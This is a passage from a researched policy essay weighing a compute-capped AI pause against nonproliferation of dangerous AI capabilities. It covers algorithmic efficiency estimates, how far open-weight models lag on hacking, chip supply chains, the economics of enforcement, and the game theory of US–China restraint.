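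The highest estimates come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, also from December 2025. Its author, Aaron Scher, looked at models from 2023 to 2025. For each level of capability, he drew a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them, to estimate how fast the required compute fell. The median line showed a 16-fold fall per year, while an average that gave more weight to the levels he trusted more showed a 60-fold fall. He expects about a 20-fold fall in the coming year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 200.

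Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter essay that reviews these studies, gives about 10 as a rough personal estimate that could change from one day to the next.

| Estimate | Yearly gain (r) | Range given | Years for 10^26 FLOP to become 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 | 1.5 to 64, with updated data | 4.2 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, 2025 | 6 | 1 to 50 | 2.6 |
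| Epoch AI newsletter | 10 | 2 to 50 | 2.0 |
| MIRI, median, 2025 | 16 | None for this figure | 1.7 |
| MIRI, weighted average, 2025 | 60 | None for this figure | 1.1 |

Other estimates also support lower figures. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites Amodei's 2025 guess of about 4 and a study of the cost of using open models, which found about 3 after adjusting for cheaper hardware.

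### Why the estimates differ

Some of the disagreement is about what to count. Ho and colleagues measured only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. Developers have since put much more effort into post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and reason through problems. Epoch AI cites a 2023 study in which a single post-training technique usually improved a model as much as using 5 to 30 times more training compute would.

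MIRI's estimate also measures catching up, which is easier than leading. A follower knows that the goal is possible, often knows roughly how the leader reached it, and may be able to train on the leader's outputs. Researchers usually count only the compute used to train a distilled model and leave out the compute used to train the original. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the original model's capabilities with 3 percent of its training compute.

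The data are also sparse, because companies seldom publish how much compute they used. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with around a fifth of the compute. Extending a line through just those two models for a year would give a 5^12-fold gain in compute efficiency, or more than 200 million-fold. Researchers discard such results, but many of the remaining trend lines also rest on only a few models.

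The more elaborate statistical methods also have weaknesses. The Epoch AI newsletter's author had assumed in an earlier paper that every company had equally good methods at any given time. The researcher Parker Whitfill objected that this could have made the estimated growth rate up to nine times too high. Developers also train models to do well on popular tests, which exaggerates progress on everything else.

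A violator of either policy will usually be behind the leading developers, so catch-up rates are the right guide to how soon someone could match an existing model, though a poor guide to how soon they could surpass it.

### How far behind the open models are

Open-weight models give a more direct measure of how quickly capabilities spread. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that since January the best of them had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, up from its October 2025 figure of three months.

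For nonproliferation, it is more useful to know how far open-weight models lag on a dangerous skill than how far they lag on average. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests AI models, measured the lag in hacking ability in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. The strongest open-weight model it tested was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks against company networks, it matched Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older than GLM-5.2. For most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months.

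Newer figures don't show the gap closing further. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of 6 to 7 months in hacking ability as of 16 October 2026, with GLM-5.3 as the best open model. Epoch AI and AISI use different tests, so this doesn't show that the gap has grown either. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the research group Lyptus found a similar lag of 5.7 months.

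These numbers may be somewhat too low. *How far behind are open models?* finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private tests that developers can't prepare for. AISI also warns that its results don't predict whether open models will match the large jumps in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

Even a one-year lag would be short for a rule meant to keep a capability from criminals. The open models are already useful for serious attacks. On 29 October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for six releases, at about $1,000 each. Mozilla had published the fixes but had not yet sent them to users.

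The lag is the time a well-funded company takes to build a comparable model and release it openly. A small group would need much longer to train one itself. If governments could prevent open releases and theft, the cost formula would better predict when small groups get the capability.

### Lowering the limits of a pause

A pause that caps training compute has to lower the cap over time to keep forbidding the same capabilities. Scher and colleagues therefore let the parties to their draft treaty change its thresholds after it takes effect. They expect models trained at the cap of 10^24 FLOP to be more capable, perhaps much more, by the time there is a treaty.

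At a gain of 3 times a year, the cap would have to fall to about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP after two years. After a little over four years, it would have to fall to 10^22 FLOP, the draft treaty's threshold for monitoring. A cap that low would ban many projects that are harmless today.

The limit on unregistered chips would also have to fall, since 16 H100s can reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week. After two and a half years of progress at the same rate, one H100 would be as useful for training as 16 were at the start. Inspectors would then have to look for single chips instead of half a million dollars' worth of hardware, and far more people own one H100 than own 16.

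Carlsmith calculates how soon a violator could catch up with a leader who has paused. If the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months, as Ho and colleagues found, a violator with 10 percent of the leader's compute catches up in just over two years. One with 1 percent takes about four and a half years. The halving time could plausibly be between 5 and 14 months, in which case the first violator would need 1.4 to 3.9 years. At MIRI's median rate, the first violator would need about ten months.

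Matching the best existing model doesn't break a rule against building a better one. At the eight-month rate, the violator with 10 percent of the leader's compute would need about two more years to train the equivalent of a model with ten times the leader's compute. The calculation also favors the violator by assuming that a secret project can progress as fast as an open, worldwide research community.

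But progress in methods helps small violators the most. In the earlier example, a violator with 100,000 hidden chips needed three years to go well beyond today's frontier, and one with 10,000 needed thirty. If methods improve threefold each year, both finish sooner by waiting for better methods before they train. With the ideal wait included, the violator with 100,000 chips takes about two years and the one with 10,000 takes about four. The smaller cluster is much easier to hide, and it now takes only twice as long.

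While a would-be violator waits for training costs to fall, inspectors have no forbidden run to find. They can still find the chips, which is a good reason for a pause to register hardware from the start.

Carlsmith thinks a large coalition could be reasonably confident that, for at least a few years, nobody would build and use AI that could end the world. He would tighten the compute limits over time to account for progress in methods, but he calls the difficulty of restricting that progress a "potentially fatal" barrier to decades-long pauses.

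### Controlling more models and more machines

Under nonproliferation, the forbidden capability stays the same while the number of models and machines that can provide it grows. Suppose the ability to guide a novice through making a pathogen first appears in a model that took 10^26 FLOP to train. On the draft treaty's assumptions about chip speed, 10,000 H100s, costing around $310 million at 2025 prices, could train that model in about four months. After a hundredfold gain in efficiency, 100 chips costing about $3 million could train a model with the same ability in the same time. A gain of that size takes 4.2 years at Ho and colleagues' rate and 1.7 years at MIRI's median.

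Regulators who began by testing the models of a few leading companies would then have to test every new model down to a hundredth of the size, including models from universities and start-ups. They would also have to track much smaller purchases of chips. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needs less uranium each year. At first, inspectors would only have to watch large stocks and enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

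Running a model gets cheaper too. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year. On hacking tasks that Opus 4.5 and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro both solved every time, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Opus 4.5 and estimated $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, based on the developers' advertised prices. Chip controls do little to stop someone who needs only one ordinary computer or a few dollars' worth of rented computing time.

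Models that are already public can also become more dangerous. Users can add better software, train them further, or simply let them work for longer. In the Lyptus tests that The Decoder describes, the length of hacking task GPT-5.3 Codex could handle rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours of human work when the researchers let it produce ten million tokens (the fragments of words in which models read and write) instead of two million. Its weights did not change. Toner worries that a new technique might suddenly make models much better at hacking after they have already spread.

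This is a problem for a pause as well, since the best open models are only a few months behind the frontier. If compute at the frontier grows fivefold a year and methods improve sixfold, four months of progress roughly triples effective compute. A typical new post-training technique would more than make up for that difference. A pause that stopped only large new training runs would therefore let people improve open-weight models beyond the level at which it tried to stop everyone. The draft treaty also limits further training of existing models, which addresses this, but that limit would have to fall as methods improve.

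### Whether a pause slows the fall

If r were the same under both policies, falling costs would weaken a pause more slowly only because its limit starts higher. But r depends partly on what frontier companies do, and a pause would change that.

While the frontier is moving, other developers have something to copy. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. By Carlsmith's arithmetic, a company with a tenth of the compute should be more than two years behind, yet Z.ai's best models trail by months. The comparison is rough because much of Anthropic's spending goes on serving customers, but it suggests that followers gain a great deal from the leaders' published ideas, departing employees and model outputs. Distillation probably isn't the whole explanation, and Epoch AI mentions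 that the researcher Nathan Lambert has argued this about Chinese models.

Under a pause, copying would still help weaker developers catch up to the best existing models, but it would not take them much further. Epoch AI notes that distillation lets a developer reach a known capability with less compute but does not give access to higher ones. To go beyond the best existing models, a developer would have to invent something new. Under nonproliferation, the forbidden capability already exists in some company's model, so anyone who successfully copies it violates the restriction.

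There is some evidence that inventing new methods depends on large amounts of compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) compared the LSTM, an older type of language model, with the transformer, which nearly all developers now use, at different sizes. According to Epoch AI, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient with 10^15 FLOP of training and 26 times as efficient with 3 × 10^16. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 came from two changes whose benefits grow with scale: the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data.

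If this is right, much of the apparent progress from new inventions comes from a few old ones whose benefits grow as companies train larger models. A cap on training compute would stop that growth. A violator with a small cluster would also gain less from new methods than the formula predicts, because r is smaller at small scales. But Gundlach and colleagues trained no model with more than 10^18 FLOP and extrapolated their results to 10^23, which is 100,000 times as much compute. They also did not measure improvements from post-training, and they took their figure for data improvements from earlier work.

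Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has also described many innovations that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". A commenter under *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* argues that most clever ideas would never have appeared without cheaper computing, because researchers find them by trial and error. This is a reasonable guess, but the commenter offers no measurements.

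Other evidence suggests that progress would continue. Capabilities improved during the year before the Epoch AI newsletter without much growth in training compute, and the author thinks better data explains this more easily than scale does. Developers now spend billions of dollars on data, including practice environments in which models learn by doing tasks, and a cap on computation doesn't stop this work. Barnett also found that many innovations took very few chips to develop. A pause that only limited the size of training runs might speed up small-scale research at first, since companies would have idle chips and researchers with nothing large to train.

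So the advantage of a pause depends largely on whether it also restricts research, which is the hardest part to monitor. If restricting research halved the yearly gain from 3 to 1.5, the violator with 10,000 chips would need almost nine years to pass the frontier instead of four. Scher guesses that a ban would cut frontier research to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level. If progress fell in proportion to effort, the yearly gain would be even smaller. Progress would probably fall by less, because the remaining researchers would try the most promising ideas first.

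AI systems that do research could cancel much of this gain. They would remain available under most versions of a pause, and a secret project could run many copies of them. The Epoch AI author thinks compute shortages would probably hold such research back, and considers a runaway acceleration less likely than before looking into the evidence, but still gives about a 15 percent chance to something as extreme as a 100,000-fold increase in efficiency within one year. After such an increase, a training run that takes 10,000 chips four months today would take a single chip less than two weeks.

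## How many actors must comply

When a dangerous capability gets cheaper, more people can afford to break the rule against it, which makes a violation more likely. Suppose each holder of a dangerous model independently has a 1 percent chance of leaking it in any year. The chance of at least one leak that year is about 10 percent with 10 holders and 63 percent with 100, and a leak is practically certain with 1,000. To bring the yearly risk back down to 10 percent, each of the 1,000 would have to be almost one hundredth as likely to leak the model. The same arithmetic applies to companies or states that might secretly break a pause.

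### Who can train at the frontier

In a paper sceptical of regulating AI development, Koonin writes that "dozens of nations and hundreds of institutions" pursue frontier AI. On this view, the knowledge is public and the computing power is for sale, so no single country can decide which capabilities will exist.

That may be a fair count of everyone doing advanced AI work, but far fewer could go beyond the best existing model. An H100 cost about $31,000 in 2025, so the 300,000 chips assumed earlier for a model well past today's frontier would cost more than $9 billion, not counting buildings, electricity and staff. The American companies at or near this level include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Their closest Chinese followers include DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba and Z.ai. These roughly ten companies fall under two governments, and the two countries together have about 88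 percent of the world's high-end AI computing capacity, according to the Federal Reserve analysis cited earlier.

The draft treaty's low cap would also bind the smaller developers behind many of the 50 to 100 models that had exceeded it by mid-2025. Matching or using an existing model takes much less hardware than surpassing it.

| Goal | H100s needed | Cost of the chips at 2025 prices |
|---|---|---|
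| Go well beyond today's best model within a year | 300,000 | $9.3 billion |
| Train a model with 10^26 FLOP in four months | 10,000 | $310 million |
| Train an equally capable model after a hundredfold gain in efficiency | 100 | $3 million |
| Run a model with one terabyte of weights | 13 | $400,000 |

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) notes that a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, and that the weights of the top open models take up about one terabyte. Thirteen H100s have enough memory to hold that much, and the draft treaty lets anyone own 16 without monitoring.

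Like Scher and colleagues, Barnett wants governments to act before anyone trains a catastrophically dangerous model, including one that could do much of the research on a dangerous successor. Once such a model exists, a pause loses most of the advantage of needing fewer actors to comply, because it has to cover everyone with the hardware to run the model.

### The companies that make the chips

Governments can also enforce a pause through the chip industry, where a few companies, such as Taiwan's TSMC and the Dutch company ASML, control each step. According to the MIRI Technical Governance Team, the group behind the draft treaty, American companies (mostly Nvidia) design the vast majority of AI chips, and South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung and the American company Micron dominate high-bandwidth memory. TSMC makes almost all the processors in only a couple of plants.

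The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea therefore have authority over the main companies at each of these steps. China is trying to build its own version of each, but MIRI describes its progress as slow. MIRI argues that if China joined the other four, countries outside the group would have almost no chance of making the most advanced AI chips themselves.

Koonin is right that anyone with enough money can buy finished chips, and controlling factories doesn't affect chips already sold. Barnett warns that the number of chips in smaller countries is growing rapidly through smuggling and ordinary trade, and that governments may refuse to let anyone count the ones at military sites.

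Barnett recommends limiting the number of chip owners by selling fewer chips directly to small buyers and letting them use chips over the internet instead. He would also allow exports of chipmaking equipment only to countries likely to accept inspections later. These measures are a small burden compared with a pause, but nobody knows how far chips can spread before a pause becomes unenforceable, so governments can't tell how long they can wait.

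Controlling the chip supply is much less useful for enforcing a rule against misuse than for enforcing a pause. Toner considers export controls useless for stopping someone who wants to stack eight chips in a basement.

### Who could acquire a dangerous capability

A nonproliferation regime has to deal with both those who already have the capability and those who might acquire it. At first, only a few frontier developers and their employees have it. The lag in hacking ability described earlier suggests that the companies that make the best open-weight models may have it within months. If one of these companies publishes its weights, everyone who downloads them has the capability too.

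Cloud providers, resellers of model access and chip dealers stand between those who hold dangerous capabilities and everyone else. Any of them might supply a forbidden customer, knowingly or not. Anthropic's first public accusation of distillation alone involved about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

The number of potential users depends on how much hardware the model needs to run. By the estimate cited earlier, between 10,000 and 30,000 data centres worldwide draw more than 0.1 megawatts, enough to power about 100 H100s, which could run seven copies of a one-terabyte model. Toner writes that a task that needed a world-class cluster can often be done only a couple of years later on a laptop with a high-end gaming chip. At that point, the potential violators include anyone with a good computer.

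*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that nuclear weapons took billions of dollars and years of work, which kept the number of countries that had them small enough to coordinate, but it puts the cost of developing frontier AI at hundreds of millions of dollars and falling. That figure is about right for matching a recent model, but too low for going well beyond the frontier. The argument is therefore much stronger against nonproliferation than against a pause.

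While only a few developers hold a dangerous capability, a regulator can put most of the obligations on them and their cloud providers, without watching every potential user. The number of companies that must comply is then small, perhaps as small as under a pause. But a single release of the weights makes those controls useless, and the regulator then has to watch users or find another point of control.

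### An economic model of counterproliferation

In his RAND report on counterproliferation, Sytsma models what happens to such a regime as the cost of acquiring a dangerous capability falls. Each actor weighs that cost against the capability's value. At first only a few find it worth acquiring, but more do as better hardware and algorithms lower the cost and knowledge spreads.

The government will tolerate only a certain amount of access. Enforcement has to cover the gap between that amount and the number of actors who want the capability. The gap widens even if policy stays the same, and the burden may eventually exceed what the regime can sustain. Sytsma doesn't treat failure as inevitable, since it requires several conditions to hold at once and policy can influence some of them.

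A simplified version with invented numbers shows how the pieces fit together. Suppose 10 untrustworthy groups would pay $310 million for a capability, and each time the price falls to a tenth, ten times as many groups would pay it. If the cost falls by a factor of r each year, then:

groups that want the capability after t years = 10 × r^t

If regulators can watch up to 500 such groups, the regime holds until the value of the formula reaches 500. The table shows the result at two of the rates of progress discussed earlier.

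| Policy | Years until failure if r = 3 | Years until failure if r = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| No further measures | 3.6 | 1.4 |
| Controls double the cost of acquiring the capability | 4.2 | 1.7 |
| Regulators can watch twice as many groups | 4.2 | 1.7 |
| Watching ten times as many groups costs only twice as much | 11.8 | 4.7 |

Doubling the price delays actors by less than eight months at the slower rate and three months at the faster one. This fits Sytsma's finding that export controls and cloud access rules gain a limited amount of time and may not contain capabilities permanently. They deter actors who find the capability only just worth its cost, but a government that values it at ten times the price will still pay.

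Sytsma finds that regulators can extend the window by investing in enforcement whose costs grow slowly as the number of actors rises. Automated customer screening might qualify, since checking another account costs very little, whereas another site visit costs about as much as the last. In the invented example, investing in such enforcement helps far more than raising the price or doubling the number of inspectors.

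He recommends using the extra time to build defences and to control the other things an attacker needs, such as biological materials. A government that followed this advice would eventually switch from tracking who has the model to tracking who buys those materials.

The model is deliberately simplified, and its practical value depends on quantities nobody has measured, especially how many dangerous groups want the capability and how much they would pay for it. Most people who can afford a capable AI system don't want to make a pathogen. If the world has only a few dozen dangerous groups, demand would stop growing once they could all afford the capability, though regulators would still have to find them among everyone else.

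Few actors could break a pause, because very few can pay for a model beyond the frontier. But a state may think superintelligence is worth almost any price. Raising the cost would deter that state only if it couldn't afford to pay, so pause proposals concentrate on denying access to the chips altogether.

### States outside a pause

If the leading country stops alone, MIRI expects the country in second place to catch up and continue development. A pause therefore requires at least the United States and China to comply. Barnett thinks it could start with an agreement between them, with each then bringing in its allies.

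MIRI lists several ways that countries outside the agreement can weaken it without building superintelligence themselves. Members have to spend money monitoring them, which may put off small countries with little intelligence capacity. A member can secretly move its research to a non-member's territory. Researchers can emigrate, and because so few people can advance the frontier, even a handful would make a difference. Companies outside can sell cheaper AI services, which gives companies inside a reason to lobby against the agreement.

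MIRI proposes rewarding countries that join and penalizing those that don't. Members would get access to the coalition's computing clusters for approved uses, and poorer countries would get technical help and help paying for monitoring. Non-members couldn't buy AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and members would ban imports of their AI services. Non-members also couldn't secretly rent members' chips, because those chips would be gathered into monitored clusters.

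Chips outside the coalition would also wear out or become obsolete, and their owners couldn't replace them. Members that wanted to leave would first have to spend 12 months helping to neutralise their large clusters. The draft treaty provides for sanctions and, in the end, sabotage against a non-member that races ahead.

The plan's success depends heavily on which countries stay outside the coalition. A small country with no chip industry would probably struggle to train a frontier model under these conditions. China would struggle only briefly, if at all, because it has its own chipmakers and several of the best AI companies. A coalition without China would be trying to contain one of the two countries that matter most, and the smuggling cases show how hard that has been for the United States.

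MIRI concedes that research on better algorithms in non-member states could also, in principle, cancel the coalition's advantage in chips, but says this would take a state with little computing power many years. By the arithmetic given earlier, a violator with 10,000 chips could pass today's frontier in about four years if methods kept improving threefold each year. The coalition would slow that research by keeping its own scientists out of it, but could not be sure by how much.

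Barnett adds that the world may become less divided between the United States and China. If more countries develop AI and fewer follow either power, a deal between the two will bring in fewer other countries.

MIRI says membership should ideally be at least as wide as that of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. That treaty has about 190 members, but they don't include some of the countries that were most determined to get nuclear weapons. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, so four of the world's nine nuclear-armed states are outside the treaty.

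The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has done better than many people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Other things helped, including American security guarantees to allies that might otherwise have built their own. The treaty can work despite four holdouts because a country that gets the bomb can be deterred from using it. But a pause meant to prevent loss of control might fail if even one country held out and built a system nobody could control.

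### Restraining oneself and denying others

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China kept their nuclear weapons, and almost every other country promised not to acquire any. In return, the other members got access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the five would negotiate towards disarmament. India has long refused to sign the treaty, which it calls discriminatory. In 2017, 122 countries voted for a separate treaty that bans nuclear weapons for everyone, but none of the nuclear-armed states has joined it.

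Nuclear powers have found it easier to deny weapons to others than to give up their own. AI nonproliferation has the same appeal, since those with the best systems get to keep them. Few governments will object to keeping dangerous capabilities from terrorists. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses game theory to study the race between great powers and finds that shared risks, including misuse and proliferation, could create conditions for cooperation on nonproliferation.

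Excluded governments would react very differently if the rules left one country with a decisive advantage over them. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers what happens if the United States gets AI that outperforms people at most or all cognitive tasks well before anyone else. Other countries might fear that the United States would use this AI to threaten their survival, and some might risk nuclear war to stop it. The paper discusses ways to reassure them, such as writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into a model's rules of behavior. This would reassure a rival only if it believed that those rules were real and that nobody would change them later.

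Nonproliferation also requires more self-restraint than the nuclear comparison suggests. A ban on publishing dangerous weights would heavily affect Chinese companies, which make the best open-weight models, and the many American companies that signed the letter supporting open weights. China would give up more than the United States, because publishing weights is one way it competes with American companies that keep their models private.

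A pause requires the leading powers to restrain themselves, which looks harder than preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities. Carlsmith argues in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that it may be less hard than it looks. He imagines two countries racing to superintelligence. The chance of human extinction is 50 percent if your country builds it first and 60 percent if your rival does. If neither rushes, the chance is 10 percent.

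A country has good reason to race when its rival is racing. But if the rival holds back, racing raises the risk of extinction from 10 to 50 percent, and winning may not be worth that. If it isn't, each country wants to do what the other does, unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, where each is better off racing whatever the other does. An agreement could then be fairly stable if both sides expected it to hold.

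Carlsmith's numbers are illustrative, and he points out that leaders may not believe anything like them. Someone who thinks the risk is close to zero will race in either case. *The Tragedy of Productivity* adds that holding back may look like weakness, because leading in AI brings a country prestige, unlike chemical and biological weapons, which bring it shame.

President Trump's remarks at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 suggest that he sees the risk as fairly small. He described AI as almost entirely good with some bad elements, according to Interfax-Ukraine's Ukrainian-language report *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*. He also opposed any global regulation that might control or restrain it. President Xi called for the United States and China to address AI security risks together and keep the technology under human control, according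 to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). His appeal did not include an offer to pause.

The US and Chinese governments are at least talking about AI. Berkowitz reported in September that a new "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides had agreed on a direct channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). After the Shenzhen summit, he said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions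 should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

None of these steps limits what either country may build or publish. The incident channel and the exchange on testing would help with both kinds of restraint, and they resemble the modest first steps that Daley and Barnett recommend. Letting foreign inspectors into data centres would be a much bigger step.

The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes export controls as one of the large disagreements left after the summit. The new American licensing rule for chips sent to five countries took effect on the day the two presidents met, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. China's commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied and warned of countermeasures. Such resentment is to be expected when a country tries to deny a rival what it keeps for itself, and it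 makes a pause harder to negotiate because a pause needs China as a partner in controlling the same chips.

Trump has suggested letting China buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, when they are no longer the most advanced. In Toner's terms, this would be a frontier target, because the limit would rise as chips improved. China might find it easier to accept than a permanent ban, but it would do nothing to stop older capabilities from spreading.

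### What the watching would cost

Toner's comparison with uranium is about freedom as well as effectiveness, because most of the landowners inspectors investigated would have done nothing wrong. She notes that some people in AI safety have argued for totalitarian surveillance as a long-term answer to technological risks, and urges those who want something milder to say so. She supports limited delays before a capability becomes widely available.

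In an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan expect strict nonproliferation to require licences for new models, restrictions on open weights and limits on access to capable models over the internet. These measures would give officials continuing power over what companies and researchers may share. Because each new technology could raise the same fears, they expect demands for this power to keep growing.

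They cite the American government's attempts to restrict encryption in the 1990s. The government limited exports of encryption software, proposed giving the authorities a way into every system, and criminally investigated a programmer who had released his code. Court rulings and executive action eventually reversed these restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. The comparison is a little too favourable to their case, since encryption can hide a criminal's messages but can't help him start a pandemic.

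Kapoor and Narayanan would put most of the effort into resilience, which means making hospitals, power grids and other likely targets harder to damage and quicker to recover. They admit that this requires many more organisations to act than nonproliferation does, but it can work even if some of them fail. If one hospital neglects its security, that hospital is at risk, whereas one company that publishes a dangerous model puts everyone at risk.

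A pause raises some of the same objections. It would restrict companies before they had caused a catastrophe, and Kapoor and Narayanan consider this kind of precaution one sign of an extraordinary intervention. They also object to governments acting by emergency order, but that objection would not apply to a treaty ratified in the normal way.

Monitoring research would be the most intrusive part of a pause. Carlsmith writes that the surveillance required for high confidence that nobody is secretly improving AI algorithms "quickly becomes extremely scary", much more so than monitoring chips. He worries that it could help an authoritarian government or concentrate power in whoever runs it. He thinks a serious law would deter most people within one country without that level of surveillance. Rival countries would want much stronger proof of each other's compliance.

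Under MIRI's plan for non-member states, members would bar their citizens and companies from funding, teaching, publishing or otherwise assisting banned research anywhere in the world. Researchers would have to know that they risked arrest even if they moved to a country outside the agreement.

The research rules of a pause would apply to a profession of some tens of thousands of people. Strict nonproliferation might start with fewer, but once a dangerous model could run on a home computer, officials would have to watch millions of people who have never worked in AI. The pause's rules could also come to cover far more people if better methods made useful experiments possible on a home computer, or if AI systems could do the research for anyone who asked.

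## What can be done once a violation is found

A rule has little force if violators expect no consequences when they are caught, however closely inspectors watch AI companies and researchers. The authorities can try to take away what a violator has gained, for instance by shutting down a training run, and they can also impose a penalty. If they can't take the gain away, the penalty has to be much larger.

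### When cheating pays

Suppose a company or government is thinking of breaking a rule. Let G be its gain from cheating, L the penalty, and p the chance that inspectors catch it in time. If discovery also removes the gain, the violator keeps G only when it escapes notice, which happens with probability 1 − p. Cheating doesn't pay when:

pL > (1 − p)G

If nobody can remove the gain, the violator has G whether or not anyone catches it. Cheating then doesn't pay only when:

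pL > G

| Chance of detection (p) | Penalty needed if discovery removes the gain | Penalty needed if the violator keeps the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9G | 10G |
| 50% | 1G | 2G |
| 90% | 0.11G | 1.11G |
| 99% | 0.01G | 1.01G |

The penalty in the right-hand column is always larger by G. This hardly matters when inspectors catch one violator in ten, because the penalty has to be very large either way. When they catch nine in ten, the extra G makes the necessary penalty ten times as large. Good inspectors therefore help a regime much more if it can undo a violation.

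An interrupted training run roughly fits the middle column, and copied weights fit the right-hand one. Suppose the penalty is losing 300,000 H100s, worth $9.3 billion at 2025 prices, and the chance of detection is 90 percent. This would deter a company that valued the forbidden model at up to about $84 billion if inspectors could stop the run, but only up to about $8.4 billion if the company could keep the model.

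The match is imperfect. A violator may learn useful methods from a run that inspectors interrupt, and a hidden run that finishes before they arrive leaves it with weights that nobody can take back. Stolen weights, though, lose some value as better models appear. Authorities can also punish a thief whom they identify a year later, so for theft p is the chance of ever finding the culprit, which may be much higher than the chance of interrupting the copying. Some violations of a nonproliferation regime, such as misuse of a hosted model, are partly reversible because the developer can cut off access.

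The inequality also applies only to violators who believe the threat and have something to lose. A government that expects superintelligence to bring lasting military dominance may put G above any possible sanction. A terrorist group may own nothing worth confiscating. Against either, the authorities have to prevent the violation or remove the gain, and they can do neither once the weights are public.

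### Whether a rival will hold back

How much a country gains from cheating depends partly on what its rivals do. In Carlsmith's two-country example, a country faces a 50 percent risk of extinction if it wins the race, 60 percent if its rival wins and 10 percent if neither rushes. He compares this to a stag hunt, a game theory problem in which two hunters can catch a stag only by cooperating, but either can catch a hare alone. Each hunter prefers to hunt the stag only if the other will too.

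Whether two countries are in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma depends on how they value the possible futures. In this example, which uses invented numbers, a future shaped by your own country is worth 1 and extinction is worth 0. If neither country races, the future is worth the average of one shaped by you and one shaped by your rival. If both race, each has an even chance of winning. The table gives the expected value of each combination of choices, and the last column shows how confident you must be that your rival will hold back before it makes sense to do the same.

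| Value to you of a future shaped by the rival | Both hold back | Only you race | Only the rival races | Both race | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.675 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.35 | 46% |
| 0.2 | 0.54 | 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.29 | 84% |
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | No level is enough |

The first two rows are stag hunts. The last is a prisoner's dilemma, which arises here whenever a country values a future shaped by its rival at less than about 0.11. Even there, racing alone gains only 0.05 over mutual restraint. If inspectors had a 90 percent chance of stopping the race in time, a penalty worth about 0.006 would remove the incentive to race. So fairly modest enforcement could deter two governments from racing if both believed Carlsmith's risk figures.

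Carlsmith adds that expectations can be self-fulfilling. If each government assumes the other will cheat, both will race, even though both would have preferred an agreement.

In the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, Muhammad Amir, a security researcher at Deakin University, argues that a freeze asks each country to give up an advantage today on faith, and that it "fails the moment one suspects defection". He prefers restraints that benefit a country whatever its rivals do, such as a rule that a human must authorise any use of lethal force, or direct lines of communication for crises.

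A suspicion that lowers a country's confidence in its rival from 95 to 80 percent would end its restraint in the table's second row but not in the first. Whether a pause survives a suspicion therefore depends on how much each side fears the other winning, and on how quickly they can find out the truth. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, an accused country must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If the explanation is unconvincing, the accuser can ask for a challenge inspection. An inspection might settle a dispute about a data centre, but a suspicion of secret research could last for years.

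Keeping dangerous capabilities from terrorists is closer to the kind of restraint Amir favours. A government that secures its companies' models makes its citizens safer even if its rivals do nothing. But the benefit is smaller if a company in a rival country publishes an equally dangerous model.

### Penalties against a state

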